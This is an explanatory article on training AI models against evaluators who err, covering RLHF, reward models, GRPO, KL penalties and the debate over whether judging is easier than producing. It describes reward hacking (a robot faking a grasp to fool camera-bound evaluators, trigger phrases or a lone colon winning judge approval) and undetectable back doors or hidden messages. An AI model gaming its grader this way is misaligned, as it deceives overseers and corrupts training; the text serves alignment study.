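# Training AI models against evaluators who make mistakes and cannot do the task themselves

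## Training on the judgement of someone who could not do the task

Many AI models learn from judgements of their own work. The model being trained, called the *generator*, produces an output. An *evaluator*, which can be a person, another model or a program, judges the output, and training makes outputs of the approved kind more likely. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, call the generator the policy. An evaluator has to recognise good work but need not be able to produce it, so the method is useful for tasks that nobody knows how to program or perform well. Evaluators also make mistakes, and training rewards whatever they approve. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the evaluators are people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT.

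### Teaching a backflip by choosing between clips

RLHF in its present form descends from an experiment in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). The robot learned without a demonstration, from a person who watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. By then it had gone through about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

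The paper's own authors chose the clips, and they were also able to program a backflip. They spent two hours writing a reward function (a formula that scores the robot's behaviour) by hand, and it worked, though OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant". On most of the paper's benchmark tasks, contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made the comparisons, taking three to five seconds for each. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed almost as well as when they trained on the simulator's real reward.

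The older way to teach without a reward function is by demonstration: a human does the task, and the model copies the performance. This asks a great deal of the human. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback instead and then optimising it. They point out that a demonstrator must already know roughly the best way to do the task, and that copying such a person "typically does not lead to strongly superhuman performance". The reason is simple enough: a perfect copy of a human performance is as good as the human performance. (The "typically" leaves room for methods that infer a goal from demonstrations and then pursue it further than the demonstrator could.)

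Judging an attempt takes less skill than making one. The evaluator only has to tell the better of two attempts from the worse, without identifying which small joint movements made the flip work, because the generator does the searching. As long as the evaluator ranks attempts correctly, the generator can keep improving, even beyond what the evaluator could do. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that this happened in Enduro, an Atari driving game, where the system reached superhuman results on human feedback. The limit is now the evaluator's skill at judging. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

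### The training loop

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the same procedure to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on tasks that included summarising articles.

The generator receives an article and writes four candidate summaries, and a hired labeller picks the best. Both research teams asked for comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores, but comparisons are not very consistent either. The GPT-2 paper reports that its authors agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where random guessing gives 25% agreement. They agreed with the hired labellers on 46% of choices between summaries of online posts, and on 38% when the task was to continue a text in a positive tone.

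**Fitting a reward model.** Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. Ziegler and colleagues collected about 60,000 human choices for summarisation, but the generator trained on two million outputs, so they trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict what the labellers would choose and used it to score the rest.

Turning choices into scores takes a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score $r$ and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B at

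$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between two summaries' scores. Suppose evaluators prefer summary A to summary B three times in four, and B to C equally often. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the scores in each pair must differ by ln 3, about 1.10. A then scores 2.20 above C, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C nine times in ten, even if nobody has compared the two. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. If the fitted model gives A a 90% chance against C, a recorded choice of A adds 0.11 (the negative logarithm of 0.9) to the training loss and a recorded choice of C adds 2.30, so the choices that the model rated least likely change the scores most. Ziegler and colleagues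 used a four-way form of the same formula.

To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, however obvious the comparison, which lowers the 90% above to 86%. This accounts for slips of attention but not for a mistake that evaluators make every time. If they all prefer the worse of two summaries because of the same feature, the formula raises the score of every output that has that feature.

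**Optimising the generator.** Next, the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used algorithm, GRPO. The generator answers the same question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the first gets a weight of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely.

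**Limiting drift.** The reward model has only seen verdicts on outputs of a certain kind, and its scores mean little far from them. Developers therefore charge the generator for straying from its starting point. In the version of Ziegler and colleagues, the reward for output $y$ to input $x$ becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the generator, $\rho$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price. Averaged over the generator's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, hence the name *KL penalty*. With β at 0.1, an output that has become a hundred times as probable as it was in the starting model loses 0.46 points, a little under half the gap between A and B above. Besides keeping the generator where the reward model is valid, the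 penalty encourages variety, and in the style tasks it kept the text coherent while the labellers attended only to tone.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. Many developers of reasoning models dropped it because their runs were longer, they wanted the generator to explore further, and their reward functions were harder to over-optimise.

The loop can then repeat with new outputs and verdicts, and there is evidence that this helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. The reward predictor had captured only part of the goal, and there were no new verdicts to correct it. In the GPT-2 work, labellers comparing summaries of online posts preferred the generator trained with continuing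 feedback 71% of the time over one trained only on feedback collected at the start. Continuing feedback made little difference on the simpler style tasks.

### Programs and models as evaluators

For some tasks, a program can judge the output instead of a person. It can compare a mathematical answer with a stored solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests, and return pass or fail. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Yang and colleagues credit it with substantial gains in mathematics and code. Because the program can check every output itself, there is often no reward model.

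An answer-checker is an extreme case of an evaluator that could not do the task. It cannot do mathematics and only matches one expression against another. Human judgement is still involved, because somebody (or some other system) supplied the stored solutions and wrote the tests, and a test suite can only catch the faults that its tests exercise.

Creative writing and open-ended questions have no single right answer to match, so developers use a learned reward model to score outputs or ask a language model to judge and score them, often using a written list of criteria. Yang and colleagues note that these scores "remain proxies for the intended objective". Programs and model judges are both *automatic graders*. They can grade millions of outputs, so they can also repeat the same mistake millions of times.

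### Proxies and errors

The *true reward* is what the designer wants, such as an accurate and useful summary or a program that works. Training uses a *proxy reward* instead, such as a reward model's score, a judge's mark or a passed test. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward without raising the true one. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anybody, and repeated rare tokens (fragments of text) that happen to raise a reward model's score.

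Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A generator that hacks its reward may score very well on the proxy even on new examples, so a developer cannot conclude from a rising reward curve alone that the outputs are getting better.

Reward hacking arises from errors by the evaluator. A *false positive* approves a bad output, as when a faulty program passes its tests. A *false negative* rejects a good one, as when an answer-checker that expects "1/2" marks "0.5" wrong. Either kind can be random or systematic. A *random error* is unrelated to the output's features. For example, a labeller might click on the wrong summary by accident. A *systematic error* depends on those features, as when a labeller reliably prefers the longer summary. An *exploitable error* is a systematic false positive that the generator can learn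 to trigger. If a checker wrongly passes an odd output that the generator never produces, the error is not exploitable, because training cannot reinforce an output that never occurs.

Selection can find such errors even without training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the generator produces N outputs and only the one the evaluator scores highest is kept. If one output in a hundred is worthless but gets the top score, a single sample has a 1% chance of being such an output, while a batch of 100 independent samples has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning usually moves a generator much further from its starting model than best-of-N does.

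### Where evaluators fall short

People and programs can misjudge an output because they see too little of it, do not understand it, or have too little time. These errors may all appear in the data as a bad output with a good mark, but they have different remedies.

An evaluator may not see the facts needed to judge an answer. For example, someone given a summary without the article cannot know whether the summary is accurate, however clever or patient they are. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls this partial observability. Christiano and colleagues (2017) may have encountered a mild case. Their system never learned to clear the first level of the Atari game Qbert from human feedback, and they suspected that the short clips shown to evaluators were confusing and hard to judge. The obvious fix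 is to show the evaluator more.

More information does not help an evaluator who cannot interpret it. Leike and colleagues give machine code, a corporate network and a folded protein as examples of things whose quality a user could hardly assess unaided. Evaluators of such things need expertise or help, and Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which previously trained models assist with the evaluation. Casper and colleagues think better practice within RLHF could deal with partial observability and careless mistakes, but they class the inability to judge hard tasks as a fundamental limit.

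Labellers may also make mistakes because they are short of time. They often earn a fixed sum per example, so they earn more per hour if they hurry. This may have affected the GPT-2 experiment, where the trained models mostly produced summaries by copying whole sentences from the article. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and a copied sentence is likely to be accurate and is quick to check. They preferred these summaries to reference summaries written by humans, though not to a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy and that the models may have been exploiting this, but they did not establish it. The models could also have copied because it is an easy way to be accurate.

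The categories overlap at the edges, since an evaluator who has the whole article but no time to read it is not much better off than one who never received it. A clearer case comes from the same OpenAI announcement that described the backflip, in which a robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects. It instead learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Evaluators watching from that one angle could not judge depth, so they approved. This could happen without the generator intending to deceive them, because they rewarded the appearance of a grasp as if it were real. In the terms above, this was a systematic and exploitable false positive, and more comparisons from the same angle would have repeated the mistake. The researchers addressed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators estimate depth.

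## Arguments about whether judging is easier than producing

People watching the grasping robot could have picked up the object themselves, but from one camera angle they could not tell whether the robot had. Training on an evaluator's verdicts depends on the opposite case being more common, where people can recognise good work that they could not produce. Jan Leike, who worked on both the backflip experiment and the 2018 reward-modelling proposal, calls this principle "evaluation is easier than generation". OpenAI planned to have AI systems do alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) while people checked the results, which would save effort only if checking the research was easier than doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) gives the principle as one of five reasons for optimism about this plan.

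### The case for the principle

The formal version of the claim comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work grows as they get bigger. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the P = NP problem as the question of whether polynomial-time checking implies polynomial-time solving. Most computer scientists believe it does not, though nobody has proved it.

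One of Leike's examples is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a logical formula's true-or-false variables makes the whole formula true. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the formula, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Cleverer methods than trying them all work well on many formulas, but no known method is fast on every formula. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a related result, that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is, in a precise sense, harder than checking statements supplied by someone else.

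Outside mathematics, Leike argues from examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. When separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

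That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The committees could also agree because they both favor work that merely looks good. Leike claims only that the principle seems true of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the gap in difficulty between solving and checking varies by task and that developers can change it. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, he points out, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. For some tasks, checking takes longer. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Developers can make checking easier by preparing an answer key for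 a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program.

Wei's *verifier's law* is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. In his view, a task is best suited to training when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the quality of the solutions, and the checker can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

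As evidence, Wei cites the benchmarks (standard tests) on which AI systems have succeeded, most of which are easy to check. But he also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore consist almost entirely of easily checked tasks, and results on them are little evidence of how AI does on other tasks. One of the properties is that verdicts correlate with quality, so the law describes training under an evaluator who is already fairly reliable.

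### The halting counterexample

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is a biased sample of problems. Problems belong to NP because their solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would only establish that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. He gives an example outside NP where checking is harder. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, is trivial because a single instruction to print a word will do, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

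The standard proof starts by assuming that a program H can always determine whether a program halts on a given input. A second program, D, takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. D then runs for ever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong either way.

Several replies under Wentworth's post point out that an evaluator never has to judge *arbitrary* programs. A program without loops or recursion (code that calls itself) must halt, and anyone who can read code can see this. An evaluator who cannot tell whether a more complicated program halts can ask for one that obviously does. The halting theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but a developer training a model does not need such a method.

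The generator can also show the evaluator why its output works. Another comment gives the example of a semiprime, the product of two prime numbers. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying two large primes, but an evaluator who sees only the product has to factor it, which takes impractically long by any known method if the number is big enough. If the generator supplies the factors, such as 83 and 97 for 8,051, the evaluator only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime. Similarly, the author of a halting program can attach a proof that it halts, and the evaluator can reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

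A more general reply is that checking can never be harder than solving, because a checker can ignore the submission and solve the problem from scratch. This is correct for the yes-or-no problems of complexity theory, but it assumes that the checker can do the task, and these evaluators cannot.

The first two replies answer the counterexample, but they lead evaluators to reward outputs that come with a reason they can follow and to reject good work that the generator cannot justify. The replies also assume that evaluators notice when they cannot tell whether an output is correct. If a program seems obviously to halt but contains a trick, the evaluator approves it and never asks for a proof. Finally, the replies assume that the generator has a reason it can give, and for some properties no such reason may exist.

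### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano has described a difficulty he calls the *informed oversight* problem, which remains even if the evaluator is more capable than the generator. Taylor et al. (2016) included it among eight research topics in AI alignment.

Suppose a developer wants a model to produce original paintings. An evaluator can see whether a painting is attractive, but whether it is original depends on how the model arrived at it. A copy of an obscure work looks original to anyone who has not seen that work, including an evaluator who paints better than the model. If the model looks up pictures as it works, the evaluator can inspect a record of what it looked at, but no such record exists for a picture it memorised during training.

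Suppose the evaluator values an original at 1 and a copy at 0, and believes that half of all paintings like the one they are judging are copies. The best estimate they can give is 0.5, whether the painting is an original or a copy. Originals and copies then earn the same reward, so training does not favour originality. If copying produces attractive paintings more reliably, training will favour copying.

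The other example uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A common choice is SHA-256, which turns any text into a random-looking string of 256 bits (zeros and ones). The developer wants a truly random string. The generator can supply one, or it can run an 80-bit secret through SHA-256 and submit the result. To rule out the second possibility by brute force, the evaluator would have to try about 1.2 × 10²⁴ secrets, which would take about 38,000 years at a trillion per second. An evaluator with a thousand times the computing power would need only 38 years, but the generator can cancel that advantage by adding ten bits to its secret.

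The generator can prove that a string came from SHA-256 by revealing the secret, since the evaluator can then run the function once to check. Proving that a string is random would require showing that no such secret exists, and the generator has nothing to reveal that would show this.

The example is artificial, but people would often want to delegate work whose quality depends on something being absent, such as code with no back door or a plan with no hidden message. A comment under Wentworth's post likens such cases to co-NP, the class of problems for which a *no* answer has quickly checkable evidence and a *yes* answer may not. Anyone who finds a hidden message can show it to the evaluator, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the plan has none.

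Both examples break the same condition. Let $U(y)$ be the true reward of an output $y$, and $B(y)$ the evaluator's score. Training on $B$ is safe if $B(y)$ is as good an estimate of $U(y)$ as the generator could make with everything it knows. If the generator has information that predicts where $B$ is too high, it can raise $B$ without raising $U$. Even a capable evaluator can fail to meet the condition, because it depends on information about the particular output, which the generator can get simply by making it. For example, the same evaluator would know whether a picture was copied if they had painted it themselves.

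### Are the important properties easy to check?

Wentworth thinks most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI is over how easy it is to check solutions in general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses Christiano considers it easy and therefore considers delegation workable. Wentworth disagrees, citing the objects in his own house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix faults that buyers do not notice. He expects alignment research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way.

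Leike acknowledges that buyers in some markets cannot easily judge quality. Nutritional supplements, for example, often lack the benefits or the amounts of active ingredient their sellers claim, because a buyer would need a laboratory to check. He thinks such markets are the exception and smartphones are more typical, while Wentworth would say the opposite.

The two sides partly disagree about what the claim is. Hidden faults in a refrigerator are evidence that checking is hard, but they don't make it easier for the buyer to build a better one. One commenter under the 2024 post restates Christiano's view as the claim that, for many tasks, people can get a result of a given quality with less work by evaluating someone else's than by producing their own. The commenter also reports that researching popular products mostly reveals merits that were not obvious. Nobody has surveyed household objects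 to find out who is right. Wentworth accepts that his view is testable but says testing it would be very costly.

Delegation may be unsafe even if judging is easier than producing. Buyers can live with a poor refrigerator, but Wentworth's argument about AI holds if just one property necessary for safety is hard to check, such as whether a system is deceiving its developers. His opponents reply that a check can be useful without catching everything.

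Suppose a check catches a certain kind of fault one time in five. If the generator commits the fault in ten outputs and the checks are independent, the evaluator has an 89% chance of catching it at least once. That is enough to discover the habit and train against it, but not enough if the first missed fault does irreparable damage. If the evaluator's error is systematic, the checks are not independent, and it may miss the same fault all ten times.

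An evaluator can also have help. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, notes that an evaluator who is told which line of code fails, and on which input, can confirm the bug much more easily than find it. This is the idea behind *critics*, models that point out flaws in an output for the evaluator. In the discussion of the halting example, a defender of the principle asked for counterexamples, specifically security holes that people struggle to recognise even after someone has pointed them out. The defender had looked at entries from a competition in hiding malicious behaviour inside innocent-looking C programs, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with an explanation.

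The objection was that if nobody can confirm a flaw, nobody will recognise it as a counterexample, so a lack of known cases proves little. The defender suggested looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes by having someone attack the program. This is a sensible way to measure how hard it is to confirm a flaw, but it does not measure how many flaws the critics have missed, which an evaluator also needs to know when deciding whether to approve the program.

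### Intent that nobody has written down

So far the evaluator has known what would count as a good output, but evaluators often don't know this, or not in enough detail to check for it. In a hypothetical from another comment under the 2024 post, a contractor hired to write part of an app returns a large piece of C code. Formal verification tools can prove that a program meets a specification, but specifying exactly what the customer wants may take as much work as writing the program.

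Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that checking has become harder than producing for coding agents, which are models that inspect, edit and run software with little supervision. Agents can now easily generate complex candidate solutions, but to check one, an evaluator has to compare it with what the user intended, which nobody can measure directly. Users often cannot state everything they expect until a failure reveals what they left out, and they can rarely predict such failures. In the team's collection of programming tasks, some instructions depended on private Slack discussions, and some tests required the program to reproduce a typo.

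Developers therefore train on a proxy, and the team argues that all the usual proxies have weaknesses. Tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to cheat, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are also cheap and can assess more of it, but a stronger generator learns to exploit them. Human experts judge accurately what the user wants and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them. As the generator improves, it also gets better at finding differences between the proxy and what the user intended. The team concludes that developers must keep improving the evaluator along with the generator, and reports experiments in which better checks reduced reward hacking.

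The team also cites Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting result to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This adds little because the replies to Wentworth also apply here. An evaluator can still ask for a program that is easy to check.

The argument from intent is harder to answer, though some of the reversal comes from a change in what "producing" means. In the Sudoku example, it means finding a correct solution. For the coding agent, it means writing a plausible candidate, and the agent may not know any better than the evaluator whether the candidate is what the user wanted. Writing a correct program may be as hard as ever, but training uses verdicts on both correct and incorrect candidates, so an evaluator who can no longer tell them apart is still a problem.

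Learning from human judgement was meant to train models to do what people want even when they haven't stated it. This worked for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, because a short clip shows the whole movement. But a large program can omit something important and show no sign of it until it receives an unusual input, so a user who could recognise the fault may never see it.

### What makes a task easy or hard to judge

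Both sides can be right about the same piece of work, because some of its properties are easier to check than others. An evaluator can see at once whether a sorting program has sorted one particular list. The generator can also supply a proof that the program sorts every list, which the evaluator or another program can check. It is harder to tell whether the program contains a back door, particularly if the evaluator is afraid to run the code before reviewing it. Leike concedes that in this case rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

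His principle is safest when the quality of the work shows in the output or in a justification the evaluator can follow, and when the evaluator can reject whatever they do not understand. Prompt feedback from the world also helps if somebody can trace a result to its cause. One comment in the Wentworth–Christiano discussion describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each worker independently succeeds 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time, and a failure does not show whether any particular worker did a good job.

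Some research is also easier to judge than other research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks alignment research is easiest to evaluate when the goal is to raise a score, harder when it involves experiments, and probably harder still when it is conceptual, because evaluators can then do little except think about it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he hopes that automating the experimental work first would produce better ways to evaluate the rest.

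Whether judging is easier than producing also depends on how strongly the generator has been optimized to win approval. NeurIPS authors write to please reviewers, but no training process has adjusted them over millions of verdicts. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant objected to Leike's plan on the grounds that selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer, and that evaluation then stops being easier than generation. Another participant answered that it is very unclear how big this problem is for alignment research. Its size depends on how quickly an evaluator's errors come to dominate as selection gets stronger.

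## Mathematical results on optimising against a fallible evaluator

The harm done by an evaluator's errors depends more on their kind than on their number. Random errors slow training down, but an evaluator who makes many of them can still train a good generator. A single exploitable error, however, can stop training from improving the outputs at all. Simple mathematical models show why, although their assumptions are only partly true of real evaluators.

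### Random errors

Suppose an evaluator passes or fails each output. Let the true reward $r^*$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Let $a$ be the evaluator's false-positive rate among incorrect outputs and $b$ their false-negative rate among correct ones. An incorrect output then earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-b$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

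With $a$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.2, incorrect outputs earn 0.1 on average and correct ones earn 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for an evaluator whose error rates are the same for every output.

GRPO, as described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward. If a share $s$ of the answers is correct, this average is $a + (1-a-b)s$. Subtracting it leaves correct answers with $(1-a-b)(1-s)$ on average and incorrect ones with $-(1-a-b)s$, and the separate $a$ has cancelled. A perfect evaluator would have given them $1-s$ and $-s$, so the errors have multiplied the learning signal by

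$$J = 1 - a - b$$

$J$, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the evaluator's pass rate for correct outputs minus the pass rate for incorrect ones. In the example $J$ is 0.7, so if the generator is right 60% of the time, a correct answer gets +0.28 instead of +0.40 and an incorrect one gets −0.42 instead of −0.60. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which adds a further factor, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*.

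Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where this signal leads. Let $p$ be the probability that the generator answers a given question incorrectly. In the simplest version of their model, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything to the right of the minus sign except $J$ is positive as long as the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the direction of learning. If $J$ is above zero, the generator's errors shrink towards zero. At $J$ = 0, the evaluator passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, and accuracy drifts without a trend. Below zero, the evaluator passes incorrect answers more often than correct ones, and accuracy falls towards zero.

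This model predicts that training eventually makes the generator perfect whenever $J$ is positive. For example, an evaluator who rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts 40% of incorrect ones has a $J$ of 0.2, and can train a generator to perfection even if it starts out making mistakes only 10% of the time. Random errors do slow training. Rad and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly twice as many steps at $J$ = 0.5 as with a perfect evaluator.

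That estimate is rough because the errors also change $\sigma(p)$. An evaluator whose only errors are false positives, at a rate of 0.3, has a $J$ of 0.7, and so does one whose only errors are false negatives at the same rate. When the generator is right 10% of the time, the formula gives the second evaluator a learning signal almost twice as strong, because the first adds a lot of noise by randomly passing some of the many incorrect answers. When the generator is right 90% of the time, the advantage is reversed. Late in training, false negatives become the larger obstacle. With them, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time, so halving the error requires doubling the total training time. Without them, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, and halving it requires increasing the total training time by a factor of about 1.4.

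The prediction also depends on how the developer trains. The equation follows the average update, as if each group contained infinitely many answers and each step were tiny, so real runs fluctuate around it. The generator must also get some answers right at the start. The equation has no KL penalty, and when Rad and colleagues add one, the generator settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model. A lower $J$ weakens the pull of the reward, so the generator settles closer to where it began and random errors do lower its final accuracy. A fixed training budget has a similar effect, because a slower run ends before it reaches the accuracy of a faster one.

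The mathematical model treats each question separately, so an average $J$ across all questions can mislead. Suppose an answer-checker is perfect on nine questions out of ten, but its stored answer to the tenth is wrong. Its average $J$ is close to 0.9. On the tenth question, $J$ is negative because the checker fails every correct answer and passes any answer that repeats the mistake, so training reinforces the mistake. Learning from the other nine questions might offset this if enough of it carries over to the tenth, but the equation does not cover learning across questions.

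A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. Cai and colleagues replace each reward $r$ with $(r-a)/J$, which turns a pass into 1.29 and a fail into −0.14 in the example. The average reward is then 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones. GRPO's subtraction and division would cancel the correction, so the corrected rewards have to skip that step. The correction also makes individual rewards vary more, especially when $J$ is small. An alternative gives passes a weight of $b$ and fails a weight of $b-1$, here +0.2 and −0.8. Correct outputs then average 0 and incorrect ones −0.7, so training makes incorrect outputs less likely without needing an estimate of $a$, which is often harder to estimate than $b$.

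These results all assume that the evaluator is equally likely to pass any incorrect output. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real graders break this assumption, for example when certain phrases make a false positive more likely. A single pair of error rates then can't describe the evaluator, and the average rates can obscure the outputs that matter most.

### A phrase that always wins approval

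Suppose $a$ is still 0.1 and $b$ is still 0.2, but the evaluator also passes any output containing a certain phrase, whether the answer is right or wrong. A generator that is right 60% of the time and does not use the phrase earns 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52 on average. One that is always right and also avoids the phrase earns 0.80, since the evaluator still fails a fifth of its correct answers. A generator that always uses the phrase earns 1.00.

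Training therefore favours the phrase even over perfection. Measured against the average of 0.52, a correct answer without the phrase gets +0.28 and any answer with the phrase gets +0.48. As the phrase spreads, it also removes the reason to be correct. If a fraction $f$ of outputs contain it, the false-positive rate rises to $0.1 + 0.9f$ and the false-negative rate falls to $0.2(1-f)$, which gives

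$$J = 0.7\,(1-f)$$

Once every output contains the phrase, $J$ is zero, and right and wrong answers earn the same reward. Accuracy may stay at 60% or drift, but the reward does nothing to raise it.

Some triggers are worse because they replace the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe model judges that can be led to approve a response containing only a colon. If every incorrect output in the example were a lone colon that always passed, the evaluator would pass all the incorrect outputs and 80% of the correct ones. $J$ would be −0.2, and training would drive out correct answers.

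An audit before training could easily miss the problem, because if the phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 incorrect outputs, it raises the measured false-positive rate only from 0.1 to 0.10009. But a generator that writes eight answers to each question would produce the phrase about once every 1,250 questions, and each time training would make it a little more likely.

A KL penalty can help here. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible generator gives each output a probability proportional to

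$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r(y)$ the output's average reward. If the phrase starts out in one output in 10,000, the best generator uses it in about 0.1% of outputs at $\beta$ = 0.1, in 79% at $\beta$ = 0.02 and in practically all at $\beta$ = 0.01. A strong enough penalty therefore contains a rare trigger, at the cost of holding back genuine improvement too, and it does less against a trigger that the starting model already uses often.

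The example exaggerates by assuming that the phrase always works. If wrong answers containing it passed only 60% of the time, they would at first score above the average output (0.60 against 0.52). But correct answers score 0.80 and should eventually replace them, unless the task is too hard for the generator to learn to answer correctly. The example also assumes that the evaluator's behaviour stays fixed. A human evaluator might get suspicious if they saw the same phrase in every output, and a developer who reads the outputs could fix the grader.

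### Choosing the best of many outputs

Pass-or-fail verdicts don't show how good an output is. Best-of-N sampling relies on scores, and a fallible evaluator can naturally be described by the correlation $\rho$ between their scores and true quality. A perfect evaluator has $\rho = 1$, and one whose scores have no linear relation to quality has $\rho = 0$. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) gives a short proof of what selection achieves when scores and quality are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and are related linearly.

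Measure the score $S$ and the quality $Q$ in standard deviations from their averages. Joint normality then lets us write

$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is the part of quality that the score misses. $Z$ averages zero and is independent of $S$. Choosing the output with the highest score uses only the scores, so the chosen output's $Z$ still averages zero. Its expected quality is therefore

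$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)]$$

The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the best of 16 therefore gains about 1.77 standard deviations with a perfect evaluator and 0.88 with an evaluator with $\rho$ = 0.5. With 1,000 draws, the gains are about 3.24 and 1.62.

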